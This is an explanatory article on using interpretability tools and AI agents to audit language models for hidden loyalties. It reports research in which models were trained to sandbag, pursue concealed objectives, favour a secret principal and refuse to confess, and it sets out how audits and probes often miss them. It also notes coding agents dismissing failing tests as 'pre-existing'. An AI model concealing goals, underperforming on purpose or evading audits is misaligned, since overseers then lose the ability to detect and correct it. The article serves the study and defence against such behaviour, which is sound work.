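| The model differs from the assistants people know | Explains the differences before the first experiment |

The third is the most serious for an audit. Suppose the newspaper editor patches the activation at a rival's name into a story about the assistant's maker, and the verdict on the data leak stays "minor". The patch may have hit the wrong layer or word, the software may have a bug, as it did in the pilot, or the company's name may not affect the verdict. A researcher would first test the tool on a pair of prompts known to work, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, then repeat the patch at other layers. A beginner is more likely to give up or report that the assistant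 is impartial.

The lessons use prompts that have already been checked, so a newcomer's first patch always works. But newcomers get no practice with failure until they write their own prompts, which nobody has checked.

A successful patch is easy to over-interpret, because the screen looks the same whether the finding would hold for a hundred other pairs of prompts or for none. PatchLens deliberately allows only one patch at a time to keep the idea simple, so a user who wants to know how far a result extends needs the systematic sweep that researchers run in code. Lincroft and colleagues admit that this version only partly shows users the limits of their findings. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which machine-learning practitioners, despite their technical background, over-trusted the output of older interpretability tools and applied it beyond what the methods supported.

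### A gauge for everyday users

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tried letting users chat with a model while a display shows readings from its activations, so users don't have to run experiments. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a test of an early version with 80 people who were designing their own chatbots. The participants misjudged how strongly their instructions would bring out 11 of 15 traits, such as empathy and toxicity. The display increased their trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

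A larger experiment followed. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, recruited 246 people to chat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose six traits to track. For each trait they found a direction, *v*, from the difference in average activations between replies that showed the trait and replies that showed its opposite. They then scored the model at each turn:

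score = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖².

Here *a* is the activation at the last token of the user's message, so the score is ready before the model replies. If *a* extends half the length of *v* in *v*'s direction, the score is 0.5. The software then rescales the scores so they can be compared across traits.

All participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned them no display, a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that updated at every turn and flagged the biggest change. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the average scores for the conversation.

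In the first chat, people's ratings of the chatbot were off by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and were no more accurate after talking to it than after only reading its instructions. In the second, people with a chart rated it more accurately than those without, by about a third of a standard deviation, and ratings were more accurate with the updating chart than with the fixed one by a similar amount. Only people who never had a chart became more confident over the study that they could predict the model's behaviour.

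The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Karny and colleagues measured accuracy against the same score that the chart displays. They argue that participants could not just copy the answer, since they had to judge a whole conversation. But someone who had watched an empathy reading stay negative for ten minutes had a strong hint. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating. The chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so this rating counted as a large error.

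The participant may have been right. The researchers had checked their scores against chatbot instructions that Claude wrote to express each trait at ten levels of strength, and the scores followed those levels closely. This shows that the scores reflect the traits a model was told to have, but not that they are right when a reply that sounds warm is scored as cold. A beginner with a gauge can't settle such a disagreement, and an auditor would have to run an experiment to do so.

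On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced a Drift Calibrator made with the MIT Media Lab, and this study is very probably the research behind it. A similar gauge for favouritism would suit the newspaper editor well, but somebody would first have to find a direction that tracks favouritism towards the maker and not just mentions of it. Finding that direction is most of the work of the audit.

### Shorter commands and borrowed experiments

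For people willing to type a command, there is InterpKit, an early test release by Davide Zani that aims to reduce common interpretability methods to one line each for any Hugging Face model. Lin and colleagues give an example that steers GPT-2 towards sea animals. The same syntax would work for the editor's question:

```
interpkit steer gpt2 "The data leak was" --positive " minor" \
    --negative " serious" --at transformer.h.8 --scale 2
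```

The command loads the model, builds a steering direction from the two words, and prints the ordinary and steered continuations together. The user doesn't have to write any code but still makes most of the decisions. They choose the words, the layer and the strength, and they have to know GPT-2's name for that layer and remember the space before each word. The result is also easy to misread. If the steered model calls the leak minor, the editor has learned that the direction works, but not whether the assistant was favouring anyone before it was steered.

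Repeating a published experiment avoids that problem, since the original researchers have already chosen the question and the controls. Zach Goldfine built a tool for this, MechInterp-Replication, while still learning the subject from ARENA, a set of coding tutorials in interpretability. The user tells an AI coding agent in a sentence which paper to repeat and on which model. The tool, which can run on a MacBook, gives the agent a standard procedure for running the experiment and checking the results. Goldfine first tried it on an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, producing a draft replication with six open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

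A learner could hardly have built such a thing a few years ago. Lin and colleagues write that making an interpretability tool now often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. Nobody yet knows how reliable the replications are, and Neuronpedia hopes to see them compared with replications done by hand. A replication only repeats the paper's test, so someone has to publish a good test for corporate loyalty before the editor can rerun it on a new assistant.

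### How long the slower skills take

Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, gives a rough timeline for getting past the beginner stage. It assumes the reader already knows basic Python and some machine learning. The first stage is at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, much of it spent on ARENA's exercises. Learners write a small transformer from scratch, practise patching and probing, and use sparse autoencoders without training any. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda suggests more ambitious work only after that, in sprints of a week or two, and expects most of them to fail.

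Nanda sorts the skills by how quickly learners find out whether they got something right. Code either runs or doesn't, so people learn to write and debug experiments within hours. Learning to explore a problem without getting stuck takes days of feedback, and learning which experiment to run next, or when to abandon an approach, takes weeks. Recognising that a convincing result doesn't support the claim is also a slow skill, though reading off the result is a fast one. PatchLens and InterpKit mainly reduce beginners' need for the fast skills.

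Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is the slowest skill to develop. In *My Research Process*, Nanda compares it to a neural network that starts out badly and needs a lot of varied training data. An experiment can produce a result in hours or days, but it may take months to learn whether the idea behind it was any good, so even a full-time researcher sees few examples in a year. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can tell a good one from a bad one, which fits the PatchLens group's generous self-ratings.

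A mentor can speed this up. Nanda reports that people entirely new to the field often publish a paper at a leading conference after a few months in MATS, a full-time training programme in which they meet an experienced researcher about once a week. Nanda considers pressing them to drop a project that isn't working one of the most useful parts of this mentoring. Nanda picked these people from a pool of applicants, so an average beginner would probably take longer. The guide's timings are also one practitioner's estimates for would-be researchers, and an auditor who only needs to run an established test could manage with less time.

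Nanda thinks better AI assistants explain much of a striking improvement in MATS participants over six months, and he urges newcomers to use them heavily for research code. For ARENA's exercises, though, the advice is to use an assistant only as a tutor and never paste in its code, because the aim is to learn rather than to finish. Beginners who start with one-line commands skip these exercises, so they miss the practice of tracking down a wrong token or a misplaced hook.

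Auditors may also never get feedback on a real audit. If the editor wrongly concludes that the assistant is impartial, the mistake may never be discovered. One remedy is to practise on models whose secrets somebody else knows. Nanda recommends the Taboo models, which hide a single word, as a starter project. The learner tries every available method and then finds out which ones gave the right answer.

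## Do these tools help auditors find hidden loyalties?

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a concealed behaviour and a second group tries to identify it. The first group can then tell the second whether it was right, which auditors of real models seldom find out.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues described an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They built a model that exploited known biases in reward models and had learned not to admit it. Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with attribution graphs. In the game, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

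The auditing teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data", and that the team without that access failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked.

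Companies that publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data, so people who audit open-weight models, including the newspaper editor, usually have to work without it, as the team that failed did. Newer tools may partly make up for its absence, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AI agents later identified the same objective using a natural language autoencoder, without the training data.

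A single game can't show how much each tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't play again, though an AI agent can start afresh each time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that Anthropic's investigator agent won the same challenge in 42 per cent of attempts. People learning to audit can practise on an open-weight copy of the model, which *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes as resistant to black-box attempts to expose its secret.

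### What a trained team could not establish

Marks and colleagues' teams knew that something was hidden in their model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, describes a harder test, in which some of the models were harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their real ability on some tests, in this case by imitating a weaker model. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

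A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, then another 80 in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
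| Maple | Harmless, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It wrote that it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was the other sandbagger. In the second phase, the team was right about Cedar and Maple but changed its correct answer about Oak.

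The blue team had trained probes to detect deception, and these correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers across many tests. But the probes also responded to harmless double negatives, and the team could not tell which readings to believe. It relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, although the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. The researchers could build probes without difficulty, but they had no way to check them against similar models whose behaviour they already knew.

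The team also ran short of time. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, which is how the team caught Cedar. The team never tried this on Oak's hacking tasks, or on Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have corrected the team's mistakes about both models. The game involved only five models and one blue team, so it gives no reliable error rate, but it shows that skilled auditors can work for several weeks and still reach wrong answers with confidence.

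### AuditBench and its 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions per behaviour. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, some more strongly than others.

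Three of the behaviours resemble hidden loyalties. A model with Self Promotion summarises information to make itself look good. One with Secret Loyalty subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. One with Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025. It could chat with the target model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each target model, or 11,648 investigations in total.

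Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous. If an auditor gave the editor ten accusations against the assistant and one was true, the editor would still have to find out which.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of those three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
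| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text that has no chat formatting. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the auditor supplies the first few words of the model's reply. These techniques are black-box, but they require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which many commercial services don't allow. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, so having the weights helps even an auditor who never looks at activations.

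White-box tools did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the lighter training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. That surprised a commenter on *AuditBench*, because the training had targeted only attempts to extract a confession through prompts. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had found a more even split. Prompting techniques worked best in two of its three settings, and white-box techniques worked best in the third.

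### Loyal in every reply, or only in some

The results behind this average varied widely by behaviour. Chatting with the model was enough to find Self Promotion reliably, because the model promoted itself in ordinary replies. Secret Loyalty was much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues, reporting on an earlier version of the benchmark, wrote that default prompting often failed to bring out this behaviour at all. In those cases, the agent could not identify the behaviour because it never saw it.

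Chatting did not often reveal Contextual Optimism either, and none of the white-box tools helped. Batches of user sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to present itself as an employee of different AI companies, which made the favouritism obvious.

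The editor could try the same thing by having the newspaper's assistant invent user messages. If the assistant had learned its loyalty from conversations about OpenAI's legal troubles, the messages might mention those troubles unusually often. That would be a lead, though a model trained on a lot of technology news might do the same.

A company assistant that praises its maker in every answer would probably not need an interpretability audit, but one that softens only certain stories is more like the Secret Loyalty models.

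### What the SAE results took to produce

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy. The agent found that the model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in other industries.

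SAEs may not help as much with other models. The content of the features makes luck an unlikely explanation for the jump from one to eight correct runs, but Sheshadri and colleagues could choose this example from 56 models, and such a jump would occur by chance about once in 130 comparisons even if SAEs made no difference. SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model. Other tools also did better on this one, with activation oracles leading to the right answer in 14 runs and batches of text completion in 15.

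The agent also never received the features in raw form. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general prompts through each model and kept the 50 strongest features at every token. If the prompts averaged 20 tokens, that would be 50,000 features per model. They then filtered the list in two stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that concerned only syntax or other low-level patterns.
2. It scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the software discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

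They chose 0.4 after trying 11 thresholds, because lower ones let in too much noise and higher ones removed too much of the evidence. The logit lens needed a filter as well. They kept only the tokens where the predictions at layer 50 differed greatly from the final ones, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 12. This measure compares two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*:

divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens.

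For example, the divergence is 12 when *p* gives one token a probability of 1 and *q* gives it about six in a million.

Sheshadri and colleagues needed models whose secrets they already knew to choose these settings. They used 12 of the 56, including the one in the SAE example, so the result in that example may be better than the result for a new model would be. Anyone can reuse the filters. Building them took programming, and setting them took judgement about what counts as useful evidence. A visitor who searches Neuronpedia by inference has to make that judgement for each feature.

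### Tools left unused

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about a model without improving the agent's success rate. They traced this "tool-to-agent gap" to three causes.

One problem was that agents barely used the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Batches of text completions reliably revealed some behaviours that agents limited to one completion at a time found in only about 15 per cent of runs. When prefilling, agents often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, such as a polite offer of help, although the technique is meant to push the model into saying something unusual.

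The batch versions solve this by having a second model, rather than the agent, write 20 or 100 varied prompts. The software runs all of them, and the agent reads the results. The agent can add a hint about what to look for. The underlying technique is the same, but the success rate rises from about 35 per cent to between 52 and 58 per cent.

The missing skill is experimental design, especially the habit of varying a test widely before drawing conclusions. Beginners also struggle with this, but varying a test is evidently easy to automate. The editor could write one pair of stories about OpenAI and Anthropic, and a script could produce a hundred more with different scandals and wording. A person would still have to check that the two stories in each pair were equally serious.

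### Noise that misleads

Some tools made the agent worse. Petri runs a model through ready-made scenarios, many of them about opportunities for sabotage, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations. Agents that read them questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

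The summaries did help with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong. Agents identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and in 17 without. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successful runs fell from 60 to 37. The agents had stopped exploring on their own and missed behaviour they would have found in ordinary conversation.

Steering towards honesty did more damage because it often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the agent then investigated. An experienced researcher would want to check whether the ordinary Llama model also confesses under the same steering. If it does, the confession isn't evidence about the target. The agent had no ordinary model to compare with, and a person using a steering tool in a browser might not think to make the comparison.

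Both groups of auditors misinterpreted their results. Taylor and colleagues' blue team doubted a correct probe, while the AuditBench agents believed false confessions. More scepticism would have helped the agents but harmed the blue team, so the useful skill is knowing how often a given tool produces the same result on a model with no hidden behaviour. Software could report this rate if its developers first ran each tool on a collection of such models.

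### Evidence that never becomes a hypothesis

In other cases, the agents had the right evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its SAE features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to this behavior. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model an impossible problem and reading the code it wrote.

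Another model becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to find the right hypothesis among so many possible ones.

Suppose the editor's search turns up features for "press statements", "legal disputes" and "cautious wording" on a story about OpenAI. All three would fit an assistant that protects OpenAI, but also one that is careful about any company facing a lawsuit, or one that copies the tone of the press release it is summarising. Someone who has edited business news might think of the last explanation before an interpretability researcher would. Forming a hypothesis draws on knowledge of both the subject and the tools, which a longer list of features does not provide.

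In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model itself to give the auditor a hypothesis. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) that made every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. When they added the adapter to AuditBench models, which were not used in this training, the investigator agent's success rate rose to 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool they tested and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether the adapter would beat the 58.0 per cent that text completion now achieves.

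The adapter also helped with the open-weight copy of Marks and colleagues' model. Across 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, the objective that connected the biases. An auditor would still have had to work out what strange habits such as adding chocolate to recipes had in common.

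Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, but each one works only on models derived from the same original model. An editor whose assistant is built on Llama 3.3 70B could download one. For an assistant built on gpt-oss-20b, somebody would first have to repeat the training with hundreds of new copies of that model.

### Planted behaviours and real ones

All these games use behaviours that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's activations. A loyalty that emerged from billions of words of ordinary training data might be spread more thinly and harder to find.

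The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how often auditing agents find it. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar divide for methods that compare a fine-tuned model with a reference, such as the original model. One method did much better than earlier tools on models trained on documents, but little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. Nobody knows which group a real company's assistant would resemble.

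AuditBench contained one behaviour that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to screen 11,060 transcripts and found that some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. This happened in a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating their experiments. The flaw was conspicuous, so it isn't a good stand-in for a subtle loyalty, but reading many conversations was enough to find it.

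The tools may look worse than they are because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model with a limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. A stronger agent might try text completion without being told to, and might recognize why a feature about programming formats matters. Like any investigator, it would still have difficulty finding a loyalty that never showed during the audit.

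### Audits for secret loyalties in 2026

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), they mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Most audits so far, however, have used models with planted loyalties.

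Lamerton and Roger tested open-weight Qwen models of three sizes, each loyal to one politician and only in narrow circumstances. They used five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and user sampling, and varied what the auditor knew in advance.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
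| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The principal, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

Each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level, so the highest figure represents five successes. Petri did no better when it didn't know the principal, giving the loyal models scores close to those of ordinary Qwen models.

The editor has an easier job than most auditors because the assistant's maker is the obvious suspect. An auditor with no suspect would have to test every plausible combination of principal (the party the model may secretly serve) and circumstances. With 30 principals, 20 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that comes to 12,000 conversations. Testing for a single suspected principal takes 400.

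Even when an auditor suspects the right principal, a loyal-looking reply is weak evidence of loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the principal and the circumstances, the smallest loyal model produced loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of conversations, while the ordinary version of that model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent. Comparing principals was more informative. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the five black-box techniques detected loyalty in 18 per cent of attempts for the real principal and in 4 to 8 per cent when the researchers substituted four other politicians.

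*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, by a participant in a July 2026 hackathon, reaches a similar conclusion about a company rather than a politician. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model gave only denials when asked about its loyalties. But when given identical business scenarios with different company names, the model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and offered public-relations advice for the other. The report is informal, covers only one model and gives no error rate, but the editor could run the same test without any knowledge of interpretability.

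Researchers have tested white-box tools much less on loyalties of this kind. Lamerton and Roger did not try any, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists white-box auditing among the defences that researchers still need to benchmark. *LoyalLens*, a small project by 2vane, reports that a probe on the residual stream separated a loyal model from a clean one every time, even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

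The clean model was a twin of the loyal one, trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens of answers, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference between them to the loyalty. But the method needs such a twin, and the editor has none for the newspaper's assistant. A probe for one principal also did not work for another. The nearest substitute for a twin is the base model, which differs from the assistant in everything the company taught it, so a probe would separate the two even if the assistant had no loyalty.

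## Can AI agents supply the missing expertise?

Developers now design interpretability libraries for AI coding agents as well as for people. These agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run programs on request. Lin expects people to use interp-engine through agents, and nnsight offers instructions that users can install in Claude Code or Codex to teach the agent the library's current syntax. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md* sets rules for agents that contribute code to the library. One rule forbids them to dismiss a failing test as "pre-existing", presumably because some agents had done so.

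People also ask agents to run whole experiments, such as the replications that Goldfine's tool supports. According to Lin and colleagues, Chanin had Claude try to improve sparse autoencoders on its own, with SynthSAEBench scoring each attempt. That task suits an agent because the benchmark returns a number and nobody has to interpret a feature.

An AI agent does most of the programming for the newspaper editor. The editor can request a patching experiment in one sentence, and the agent looks up the module names, writes the hooks and fixes any errors that crash the program. The agent may miss mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as running an analysis written for TransformerLens 2 on the unadjusted weights that version 3 loads.

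### Searching 131,072 features

One task in an audit is to find the feature that represents a concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to ten agents, each using a different language model. For each of 20 concepts, including cats, Portuguese, job postings and descriptions of clinical symptoms, the agent had to choose one feature from a dictionary of 131,072 for Gemma 2 9B.

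The agents had no labels to search and no internet access. They wrote their own test texts, up to 64 at a time, and the software returned either the features that responded most strongly or the readings for features the agent had named. An agent could repeat this any number of times before submitting its choice. Tan and colleagues then used texts the agent had not seen to compare its choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. Some of these texts expressed the concept, some were easy to confuse with it, such as English sentences about Portuguese, and some were unrelated.

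They calculated three scores:

rank = 100 × 2*r*ₑ / (*r*ₐ + *r*ₑ)

selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1)

steering = 100 × (*T* − *C*) / 4.

In the first formula, *r*ₐ is the average rank of the agent's feature and *r*ₑ is the average rank of the expert's. The software ranks all features in the dictionary by their activation on texts about the concept. If the expert's feature ranks fifth on average and the agent's ranks fifteenth, the score is 50. AUROC is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a text from the other two groups. For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in Gemma's replies. *T* is the average rating with the feature added, and *C* is the higher of the average ratings with no steering and with a random direction. Negative selectivity and steering scores count as 0.

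| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |

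Kimi K3's selectivity of 92.91 means that, about 96 per cent of the time, its features ranked a text about the concept above another text. The expert features did so more than 99 per cent of the time. The gap in steering is much wider, as the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts scored 57.75.

The steering comparison puts the agents at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they could measure activations but couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. Some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's steering presets, which people had presumably chosen because they steer well. Tan and colleagues also tuned the steering strength for the agents' features to keep the replies coherent, but used a preset strength for the experts' features. The gap in steering results is good evidence that a feature's activations don't show how well it steers. An agent that could test steering might do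 considerably better.

### Good experiments, misread results

The agents often designed sensible experiments. When looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried phrases that contain the letters "cat" but aren't about cats, and the candidate scored 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". Opus 5 concluded that the feature detected the letters, rejected it and chose the same feature as the experts.

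For Portuguese, the same model wrote an equally good test, which used one sentence about a morning trip to the bakery, written in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted scored higher on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with this feature never made Gemma write Portuguese, and its three scores averaged 13.9. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its feature scored 70.25 on a patient's medical history that contained no symptoms, which suggests the feature responded to the format of clinical documents. GLM-5.2 dismissed this score as negligible in its report.

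More searching did not reliably improve an agent's score. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per concept but scored lower overall than Kimi K3, which wrote 39. The agents also differed in how carefully they checked a promising feature. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the expert feature about equally often, but Opus usually wrote new texts to test it, while Sonnet often passed over it without testing it directly.

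Some choices had no single right answer. When selecting a feature for real-estate listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected one that also responded slightly to other advertisements. Kimi K3 accepted it and got stronger steering, but the share of garbled replies rose from 32.5 to 52.5 per cent. An auditor who wants to detect a concept would probably prefer the more specific feature, and would need to tell the agent that detection is the goal.

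### Circuits with known answers

To explain a circuit, an agent has to work out what each component does and test the explanation, which takes more than finding a feature. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits. They come from small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The circuits have two components on average and ten at most.

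The agent HYVE starts with a list of a circuit's components and a few inputs and outputs. It examines one component's activations, proposes what the component does, and plans an intervention that could refute the idea. It then runs the test using tools built on TransformerLens. If the test refutes the idea, HYVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels and a one-sentence description, and states what the whole circuit does.

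| Model running HYVE | Correct role labels | Description score (0–1) | Correct task | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The agents look better when judged on role labels than on descriptions. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same label, "mapper", so an agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. The description scores measure how well the agents explained what each component does in its circuit, and none exceeded 0.59. Khan and colleagues used two language models as judges and kept the lower score, so this measure is strict.

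The agents failed mostly at testing hypotheses and seldom at forming them. In a sample that people checked by hand, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but nearly half its code failed to run. The agents got array dimensions wrong, misused TransformerLens functions and miscounted token positions because of the start-of-text token. Other tests ran but did not address the hypothesis. One agent, studying a component that detects spam keywords, proposed that the component gathered information from earlier tokens, then planned a test that ignored this part of the hypothesis.

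Testing improved the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini's task accuracy fell from 83 to 69 per cent and Claude's from 75 to 65 per cent.

They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which ran on the same Claude model but could choose its own method. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, in about 77 per cent of cases, but it intervened on the model in only 15. In 12 cases it only observed the model, and in four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. These guesses may be correct, but they are of little use in an interpretability audit, which is supposed to find what the inputs and outputs don't show.

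The models ranked differently on a circuit from an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Khan and colleagues had them describe ten components involved in adding three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, but here it often treated a logit-lens reading as proof that a component influenced the answer. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but it shows that an agent can do well on small test models and badly on a real one.

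### When the agent already knows the answer

Benchmarks based on published research are less reliable still. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the components of six circuits that researchers had already studied. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts.

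One of the six was the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the paper on the circuit. None of this was apparent during the analysis, where Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit, mostly used its own terms, and gave explanations that did not fully match the published ones.

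To find out how far the agent depended on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled copies:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Claude's accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise (α) but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Its accuracy would not have fallen if it were only reciting the paper, so it did use the evidence. The stable accuracy at lower noise is ambiguous, because Claude might have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

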